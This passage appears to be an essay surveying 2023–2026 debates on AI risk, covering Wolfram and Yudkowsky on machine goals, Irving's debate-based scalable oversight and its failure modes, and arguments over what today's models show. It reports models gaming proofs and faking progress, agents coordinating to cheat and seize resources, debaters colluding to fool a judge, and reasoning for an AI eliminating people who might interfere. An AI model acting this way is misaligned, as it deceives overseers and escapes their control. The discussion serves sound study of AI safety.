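MLST's list shows more than twenty minutes on "teleological" versus "mechanistic" explanations, meaning explanations by purpose and by parts. Wolfram asked whether an AI's "wanting" is a fact about the machine or just one way of describing what its mechanism does. People can say that a ball rolling into a valley is seeking the lowest point or that gravity is pulling it, and the first description adds nothing to the second.

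Wolfram had doubted for years that intelligent systems contain anything special. In an earlier interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stephen Wolfram*, he said there "really isn't a bright line between the intelligent and the merely computational". People say the weather has a mind of its own, and it does carry out computations. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, he argued that goals come from human biology, psychology and culture. People supply the goals and machines automate carrying them out, so on this view a machine with a goal of its own is close to a contradiction.

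Yudkowsky replied in terms of steering, as MIRI does: a system has a goal if it reliably pushes the world towards some outcome. This can be tested in a way that doesn't depend on a choice of words. The ball stops when a wall is put in front of it, while Stockfish looks for another way to win when it is blocked. Stockfish's code explains each move without mentioning desire, but a bystander who assumes it is trying to win can predict the result before the game starts. In Wolfram's terms, a goal is a pocket of reducibility, because it lets an observer predict the outcome without running the steps.

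Wolfram's doubt is still somewhat justified for today's models. The shortcut works only if the observer knows the goal and the system is good at reaching it. Nobody wrote down a goal for a trained network, and it may have many habits that don't together form a goal. The steering test can show that such a network pursues something in the situations people have tried, but not what it would pursue in others.

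By May 2026 Wolfram was describing AIs in much the way Yudkowsky does, and he no longer seemed to find it odd to say that a machine is trying to do something. He said AIs are "always trying to get to the thing that they were asked to get to", and that if they can win a game by pressing the stop button at the right moment, they will. He had seen a language model "prove" a theorem by adding a new axiom partway through that amounted to the theorem itself. When asked to prove that rule 30's middle column is balanced, a model ran the rule for four steps, counted equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and reported progress. These models took shortcuts to goals that people had given them, which is a much milder problem than having secret goals of their own.

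### Consciousness and alien physics

Wolfram also asked why human consciousness should matter more than any other computation. If a storm's computations are as sophisticated as a brain's, then replacing people with machines swaps one set of computations for another. In a later interview, The Trajectory's *Stephen Wolfram*, he says that ideas like goodness and suffering may not apply beyond the present human context.

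Yudkowsky presents his preference for people as his own, not the universe's. He has long said that he would also welcome a future of nonhuman minds if they were conscious, enjoyed their lives and cared about one another, but he expects AI built with present methods to leave nobody like that. A LessWrong reviewer of the conversation had the impression that Yudkowsky was frustrated because he couldn't get Wolfram to say that everyone dying would be bad. The reviewer thought they could have skipped the philosophy, agreed that they would rather not die, and discussed whether it was going to happen. Wolfram's view that goodness exists only in the human context doesn't make extinction matter less, because human extinction would then destroy all goodness.

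The discussion of physics went much the same way. Wolfram argues that the laws of physics people perceive depend on how people are built. Light crosses 100 metres in about a third of a microsecond, while a person needs about a tenth of a second to recognise what they are looking at. The light's travel time is too short to notice, so people think of space as a single scene that changes from moment to moment. A mind that worked a million times faster would recognise things in a tenth of a microsecond, before light from 100 metres away could reach it. It might have no use for our idea of space, and its physics could be very different from ours but just as valid.

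According to the LessWrong reviewer, Yudkowsky answered that the universe runs on quarks everywhere, whatever anyone believes about its laws. Wolfram agreed that, to us, the AI would still appear to obey our physics. That seems to be enough to address the question of survival, since people can ask in their own terms whether the AI kills them. The reviewer was surprised that Wolfram didn't draw this conclusion. If anything, an AI with a different understanding of physics should worry people more, because it could notice regularities they have missed and use them to do things they didn't know were possible.

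### Whether an arbitrary goal is lethal

Yudkowsky and Wolfram came closest to agreeing in the last ninety minutes. Wolfram thinks of a trained network as an assembly of computational pieces that happened to be useful during training, and he could see how accidental quirks in the pieces might cause trouble later. He accepted that an AI would probably end up with at least one goal its makers had not intended. Then he asked whether a goal picked arbitrarily from all possible goals would usually be lethal to humans.

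Wolfram's intuition was that it wouldn't. He compared the space of goals to the variety of mollusc shells. Simple growth rules produce a huge range of shapes, and nearly every one suits some animal's way of life. There might likewise be a niche for each strange goal. Yudkowsky answered with instrumental convergence, the idea that more resources and less interference help to achieve any goal, however strange.

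The comparison with shells leaves out power. Molluscs with different shells can share a sea because none is strong enough to take it over, but Yudkowsky is talking about an AI that would be strong enough to take over. Instrumental convergence is also an incomplete answer, because it implies that an AI would have some reason to get people out of the way without showing that the reason is strong enough to act on.

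Readers of the review argued about this using Yudkowsky's old example of an AI that must produce a copy of a strawberry, identical down to its cells. The question was why that task would lead the AI to kill anyone. One reader said that the task might need decades of research, which a nuclear war could interrupt, so an AI that wanted to be nearly certain of success would do best to take over the world first. Another thought it would be easier to disable the nuclear weapons. The first reader replied that governments would repair them, build new ones from stockpiled uranium, or mine more. Ruling out nuclear war for decades would take a drone army guarding the uranium, or the ability to persuade every nuclear power to disarm permanently, and anyone who could do either could more or less take over the world.

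The second reader didn't think the nuclear details mattered much, but wanted to know what makes any useful system "go that hard". An AI satisfied with a 95 percent chance of getting a strawberry has no need to guard uranium mines, though one that keeps working to raise its chance from 99.99 to 99.9999 percent might. The reader also suggested that if killing everyone were easy for the AI, it might as well do it, because people who noticed what it was willing to do would try to switch it off.

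That second route can be written as a comparison. Suppose that people have a chance p of interfering with the AI, that their interference would cost it an amount L of whatever it values, and that removing them would cost it c. An AI that cares nothing for people gains by removing them when

p × L > c.

Greater capability makes c smaller, which favours Yudkowsky, but it also makes p smaller, because people have less chance of stopping a much more capable AI. That leaves his other reasons, that people could build a rival and that the AI would want their land and matter. Still, much depends on quantities in the inequality that neither man estimated.

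Wolfram ended by asking Yudkowsky to firm up his back-of-the-envelope calculations, because they had different intuitions. The reviewer found this exasperating, since Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to firm up those intuitions. But Yudkowsky had given reasons to think that most goals are dangerous, not the calculation Wolfram asked for, which would also need estimates of what share of goals are dangerous and how hard a trained system is likely to pursue them. Wolfram had not supported his own point about shells with a calculation either.

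### Reactions to the conversation

The LessWrong reviewer, who thinks powerful AI will kill everyone, was "incredibly frustrated" by the first hour, in which Wolfram kept raising objections that Yudkowsky had answered at length in 2008. In the second hour Wolfram began to ask relevant questions, and the reviewer enjoyed hearing two clever people try to understand each other. The reviewer preferred the conversation in some ways to Yudkowsky's chats with Ngo, who knew the arguments far better, because Wolfram worked out for himself where bizarre goals might come from.

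Commenters on the forum were harder on Wolfram. One complained that he hadn't done the reading. Another called him deliberately obtuse and recalled Yudkowsky comparing the conversation, near the end, to reporting a forest fire to someone who first wanted to define fire. That commenter also partly blamed Yudkowsky, saying that he explains things vividly but spends too long on contrived examples and rarely persuades people who are new to his ideas.

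Wolfram had one defender there, who had spent about ten hours studying his work. In the defender's reading, how much of the world an agent can predict depends on how fast it computes, so different agents will be good at modelling different things, and "general intelligence" becomes an odd idea. The defender thought well-organised networks of people might therefore outcompete a single AI, but admitted that Wolfram gets caught up in his own way of describing the world and hardly engaged with questions of what people ought to do.

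Bill Benzon, who reviewed the conversation on his blog New Savanna, had expected the two men to talk past each other. In *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) he wrote that they did at times, but then worked hard to understand each other and managed to "find one another by the 4th hour". He still found the conversation too rambling to recommend and thought the material on computation and AI risk would fit into about 2,000 words. A LessWrong commenter reported that some people on Twitter who want AI to go faster had announced that Yudkowsky had been destroyed, but doubted that they had watched any of the conversation.

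### What Wolfram has said since

In his closing remarks, Wolfram said that he could be convinced, and that he couldn't process much of the discussion "in real time". One commenter on LessWrong took this as a sign that he would think it over afterwards. They gave a 20 percent chance that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious frontier AI research, and a 6 percent chance that he would become more optimistic about it. Otherwise, they expected him to go quiet or stay non-committal.

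The 18 months ended in May 2026, and Wolfram does not appear to have publicly opposed the research. In October 2025 he mainly doubted whether it would work. He said there was little evidence that language models would become much stronger or smarter, and he dismissed the hope that enough money would produce an "AGI miracle", meaning an AI that suddenly does everything people do. It reminded him of a medieval story about a man who took a king's money to teach a horse to read and kept asking for more. His doubt about stronger models now looks mistaken, because a year later METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

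In May 2026 he spoke more about control, but as a practical matter. He said that trouble starts when people expect an AI to get things right and stop checking. He thought nobody should let an AI flip a switch that moves $100 million, because a decision that large justifies spending $50,000 worth of a person's time on it. Autonomous weapons worried him more, since people may soon be too slow to make the decisions themselves. He wasn't opposing frontier research, and it is hard to call his remarks more optimistic, so the outcome the commenter thought most likely seems to have happened. One forecast of 20 percent isn't enough to judge the forecaster's skill.

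Wolfram came closest to Yudkowsky's worry that month while talking about software licences. He imagined people writing a constitution for AIs, building it into all of them, and then finding a mistake in it. The AIs might answer, "we're in charge, and these are our rules". He had once looked through the constitutions of about a hundred countries to see how they allow for change. Some require a supermajority, and others leave it to a supreme ruler. Several post-Soviet ones seem to require a committee to consider forming a committee, and so on without end.

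In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, published in September 2026, Wolfram called modern AI "unquestionably useful" to mathematicians. He was impatient with people who want to hand the whole subject over to it. He wrote that an AI can combine results from millions of papers, but that mathematics depends above all on which questions people choose to ask.

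## How hard alignment is and what uncertainty implies: other critics, 2023 to 2026

Most of Yudkowsky's other opponents grant that AI could be catastrophic, but they think he is too sure, and they dispute his view that nobody now alive will solve alignment in time.

### Aaronson and Marcus on solving small problems

In 2023 the podcaster Coleman Hughes brought Yudkowsky together with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that large language models are close to human intelligence. Aaronson recalls in *Will AI Destroy Us?* that he and Marcus sometimes opposed Yudkowsky, that he and Yudkowsky sometimes opposed Marcus, and that Yudkowsky and Marcus occasionally opposed him.

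Yudkowsky said that alignment was beyond this generation, and that researchers were collecting little solutions that would not scale. Aaronson replied that science normally works this way. When a problem is too hard, researchers try a piece of it, and if that is still too hard, a smaller piece. He also thought AI safety had finally become an empirical subject, because people could learn from systems already in use. But he conceded that this time there might not be enough time for this process to work. His hope therefore depended on speed, the question Yudkowsky and Hotz could not resolve.

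Aaronson and Marcus both opposed Yudkowsky on policy. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty that would put all advanced AI chips in monitored data centres and ban training anything more powerful than GPT-4. If North Korea stole chips and built its own data centre, the signatories would have to be ready to destroy that data centre. Aaronson worried about causing a catastrophe while trying to prevent one. Marcus agreed that it was too early to bomb anything, but he wanted governments to start drafting treaties. Microsoft had kept its chatbot Sydney running after it behaved very strangely, and Marcus took this as a sign that companies would do whatever they liked.

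Marcus thought extinction unlikely because some people would be out of reach in Antarctica and others would survive any given pathogen. The point about pathogens is fair, but Yudkowsky had already mentioned waste heat, which would also kill people in Antarctica. Marcus also disagreed with Aaronson about GPT-4. Aaronson was struck that one system trained on internet text could write code and poetry and solve school mathematics problems. Marcus answered that it did none of this reliably and still made illegal chess moves after being trained on many games.

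Aaronson passed on one listener's verdict from Twitter, which was that skipping all his parts had made the recording almost bearable.

### The cost of waiting

In January 2026 Yudkowsky met three people he had known since the 1990s through a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Max More, a philosopher, argued that not building advanced AI is dangerous too. Everyone alive will die of ageing or something else, he said, and AI could help prevent that.

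A rough calculation shows when this is a good reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. Suppose, generously to More, that advanced AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay is still worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

To be justified, a fifty-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 37 percentage points. Anyone who shares MIRI's estimate of more than 90 percent should accept even a delay that long, provided it removes most of the risk. Scott Alexander's estimate is below 37 percent, so he should want a shorter delay. Counting future generations favours waiting much more strongly, because extinction would prevent all of them from living.

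Mark Miller, a senior fellow of the Foresight Institute, objects to a pause for another reason. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, he told Yudkowsky in a four-hour conversation in 2025 that a pause would make a single superintelligence more likely to dominate the world, which he considers the greatest danger.

Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist, took a middle position on the January panel. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he thinks the risks are real but that approximate safety, from several layers of defence, might be enough. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but a stack of slices may have none that go all the way through. If five safeguards each stop nine failures in ten, and they fail independently, then one failure in 100,000 gets past them all. This works well for accidents, but a superintelligence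 trying to get through would look for holes that line up, so the safeguards would no longer fail independently. Layers should therefore help most with AIs near human level, whereas Yudkowsky fears AIs well beyond it.

"We're all good people," Natasha Vita-More told the other three. "We're not aligned." She meant that people with different values manage to live together, which is true, but none of the four could overpower everyone else.

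Yudkowsky did not persuade the reviewer in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), who calls himself firmly pro-AI. Yudkowsky had argued that today's models are black boxes whose makers can't tell how they work. The reviewer replied that people are also black boxes to one another and sometimes act in horrible ways nobody foresaw, and that we have to accept this to live in an interesting world.

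### Geoffrey Irving and scalable oversight

Yudkowsky's best-informed opponent of 2026 was Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research. He and Yudkowsky debated for ninety minutes in August at ILIAD III, an alignment conference.

Yudkowsky proposed that they find out where they disagreed before arguing. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they were to take turns stating a belief that the other might reject. The listener would hold a hand near the floor for slight disagreement and high for strong. This is a simple remedy for the fault Miessler found in the Hotz debate, where neither man stopped to isolate the point in dispute.

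Yudkowsky went first and said he expected "superalignment", the alignment of superintelligence, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving put his hand up, then corrected himself and signalled strong disagreement. They discussed how Resolution's work is supposed to help, then argued at length about scalable oversight.

Irving is far from confident himself. In June he had told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that he expected superintelligence in two or three years. He said the leading companies all have much the same plan: train the models to have a good character, use AIs to help supervise AIs, and monitor everything closely. He thinks this could work, but he also thinks nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways, and he expects a "phase shift" when models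 become stronger.

Around 2018 Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, argued to Irving that a model trained on enough good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew. Irving trusts this less than many people at the AI companies do, and he has seen a small version of it fail. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that mostly answered factual questions and had learned fairly well not to say racist things. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered questions politely, but it would also write appalling racist poems.

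Yudkowsky's dragon story makes the same point. Irving also agrees that a bad enough failure might leave no chance to try again. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks people can study the shift in advance. Resolution plans to use mathematics and scaled-down experiments that reproduce the particular problems of supervising something smarter than oneself. Irving would consider it useful to prove that some method must fail, since companies could then stop relying on that method.

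Scalable oversight means methods for judging work that people can't check unaided. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. If the people training the AI don't understand the science, they can't tell it whether its report is right, so they need help from another AI. One way to get that help is to have two AIs argue opposite sides while a weaker judge decides. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* traces this idea to *AI Safety via Debate*, a paper Irving wrote with Christiano and Amodei.

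Suppose a judge must decide whether the total of a ledger with 1,048,576 entries is correct, but has time to check only one entry. One AI, A, says the total is right, and another, B, says it is wrong. A must state a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the two must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and B points to it. A then splits that half in two and gives a subtotal for each part, and so on. After twenty rounds a single entry is left, because 2^20 = 1,048,576, and the judge looks it up. If A lied about the total, B can always steer the argument to an entry that exposes the lie, so the judge doesn't need to trust B.

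Irving and his co-authors showed in 2018 that this works for much more than sums. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only short calculations could settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes working out who should win many kinds of board game. Without debaters, the same judge could confirm only answers that come with a short proof. Irving and his co-authors also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a neural network given only six pixels of each image. When two debaters chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

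Real debaters are not perfect. In a later paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Hilton, Marie_DB, Irving and colleagues call debate a promising method for "part of" the alignment problem. Even for that part, they say debate still needs good human input, some guarantee that the AIs explored enough strategies in training, and a solution to "obfuscated arguments".

B could win the ledger debate because B could add up each half and see which subtotal was false. In an obfuscated argument, B can't find the error this way. Suppose A's case is a chain of a million reasoning steps, one of them wrong, and neither AI can tell which. B may have good grounds for thinking the conclusion false, but has to guess which half contains the error each time the chain is split. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million, so A will nearly always win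 with a bad argument.

Yudkowsky has long been sceptical of debate between AIs as an alignment method. A commenter on his 2021 chats with other researchers raised an objection he thought was close to Yudkowsky's own. An AI that is really trying to win will mislead the judge if that works better than good arguments. Its opponent is supposed to expose the tricks, and within the game it has good reason to, because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and they have nothing to bargain over. But if both AIs also have a goal outside the game, such as freedom from human control, they could both gain by deceiving the judge together.

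The dispute with Hotz about cooperation therefore matters more here than it did in 2023. Hotz was thinking of rival AIs, but the two AIs in a debate may well be copies of one model, and copies should find it easier to trust each other. There is already some evidence that AI agents can work together against their supervisors' wishes. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary, describe swarms of agents at OpenAI that summer coordinating to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. But nobody had trained those agents to expose one another, which is the purpose of a debate.

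Irving's hopes depend on that difference. He told Reed about Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could choose when to call a vote. Johnson would watch from the chamber as senators left for the bathroom or a snack, and call the vote when enough of his opponents were out. Irving thinks the game was badly designed, and that Johnson won because nobody of equal skill was working against him. A second Johnson could have told everyone about the trick, and they would have changed the rule.

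The example supports debate as long as the weaker party can understand the trick once somebody explains it. Any senator can see what is wrong with calling a vote while people are out of the room. Some of a superintelligence's tricks might take a million steps to explain, which would put the second Johnson in the same position as B with the obfuscated argument. Debate also works only if the second Johnson would rather expose the first than share power with him.

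Christiano, who helped invent debate, doesn't expect it to be enough either. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano thinks no current approach alone has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano hopes AIs will find the solution while improving one another. Yudkowsky warned Ngo against a similar plan in 2021.

Irving and Yudkowsky are closer on policy than their raised hands suggest. Irving wants governments to slow AI down now, and says that agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough. He isn't much worried about the downsides of a slowdown, because people have barely learned to use existing models and could go on finding uses for them for ten years.

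### The lottery argument

In May 2026 Yudkowsky debated an anonymous Twitter user, 47fucb4r8c69323 ("47F"), who said he ran an AI lab and had paid $10,000 to debate him. The host, Liron Shapira, shares Yudkowsky's views on AI. Shapira (2026), in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, said Yudkowsky didn't need the money but wanted people to have a way to show they were serious.

47F announced at the start that he forfeited. He spent much of the next fifty minutes arguing that Yudkowsky's rhetoric could lead somebody to attack AI researchers, and Yudkowsky repeatedly said that nobody should do this. 47F also argued that the future is unpredictable, so nobody is entitled to predict doom with confidence, a claim that many people find persuasive.

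Yudkowsky answered with lottery tickets. In a lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49, the number of possible results is

(49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 13,983,816.

Nobody knows which lottery combination will come up, but anyone holding one ticket can be almost certain of losing, because nearly every possible combination is a losing one for them. Likewise, Yudkowsky doesn't know what a superintelligence will want, but he thinks nearly all the things it might want would leave no people alive.

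This refutes 47F's claim as he made it. Uncertainty about an AI's goal doesn't imply uncertainty about whether people survive, let alone even odds. But the same reasoning would let an optimist who thinks nearly all goals are harmless predict survival with equal confidence. The lottery reply also needs the premise that goals compatible with human survival are as rare among the goals training produces as winning tickets are in the draw. Yudkowsky can rely on a weaker premise, because if the rest of his argument holds, MIRI's figure of 90 percent requires only that fewer than one in ten of these goals be compatible with survival.

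People know the odds in a lottery because they know how the machine picks the balls, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how training determines an AI's goals. Wolfram asked whether an arbitrarily chosen goal would be lethal, but training doesn't choose goals arbitrarily. It can hit a very small target if it is aimed at that target. For example, far fewer than one in 14 million strings of a hundred letters and spaces make sense in English, yet a language model asked for a sentence produces one nearly every time.

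Yudkowsky's side can reply that trainers see the text a model writes and can correct it, but don't see its goals. MIRI argues that many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training. The outcome therefore depends on how likely training is to produce a safe goal rather than an unsafe one that leads to the same behaviour. The lottery analogy illustrates what would follow if that probability were tiny, but gives no reason to think it is.

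The longest verdict on the debate was generated by Claude Opus 4.7 from a machine-made transcript that a LessWrong user gave it. The verdict was that Yudkowsky had won easily because 47F hardly made an argument. A language model's opinion of a transcript deserves little weight, especially on a debate about whether to trust AI. A Substack writer criticised Yudkowsky, who wore an odd costume, for behaving more like a politician than a scientist. Several of the writer's readers thought the description fitted 47F better, since he had prepared little besides nicknames and puns. One reader blamed Yudkowsky's "hyperbolic certainty" for provoking the whole affair. Shapira later talked about raising another $10,000 to get Yudkowsky back on the show, and his producer said they would just need "a sacrificial lamb".

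### Whether today's AIs are evidence

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a better case against the lottery premise six months before that debate, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They published it on the website of their company, Mechanize, and open by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a standard argument for AI doom, and complain that it has hardly any empirical evidence. They say one chapter contains "effectively zero empirical research".

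The complaint that MIRI's theory is "unfalsifiable" is strongest against the claim that training picks an AI's goals as if by lottery. That claim can be checked against evidence, and people have now trained a great many models. If most of these models treat people decently, that is at least some reason to think training doesn't pick goals at random. MIRI answers that a scheming AI would behave well until it had a chance to win. But if good and bad behaviour both confirm the theory, no test short of the catastrophe itself can count against it.

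After a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that it is silly to demand empirical evidence about something that doesn't exist yet, and that a chain of logic can show a danger in advance. The commenter added that when researchers do get a model to misbehave in an experiment, people dismiss the result as artificial. That complaint is fair, but the argument about logic doesn't support the lottery premise, because no one can work out what training produces from logic alone.

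Yudkowsky has taught for years that if seeing something would be evidence for a claim, then looking and not seeing it must be evidence against the claim. Suppose that someone gives even odds that a model would betray people, and thinks a treacherous model would slip up in testing 60 percent of the time and a trustworthy one 20 percent. If the model passes without a slip, the chance that it is treacherous falls to

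0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3.

So a model's good behaviour should reassure people a little, but less if the model is better at hiding. If the theory's defenders accept this, the theory isn't wholly unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and colleagues treat the escapes and break-ins of 2026 as signs of what is coming, so if there had been none, they should have become somewhat less worried.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned". evhub would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would, though it was a close call. On the lottery premise, a model that compares this well with a human should be nearly impossible. But evhub remained very worried about later models.

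Erdil no longer sounds much like an optimist, though he has not become a pessimist. In November 2026 he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected a fight but found that they agreed on a lot. Erdil put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They agreed that even a 20 percent chance warrants a serious plan. They still disagreed about how AIs would treat people if they vastly outnumbered and outthought us, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem to be nice.
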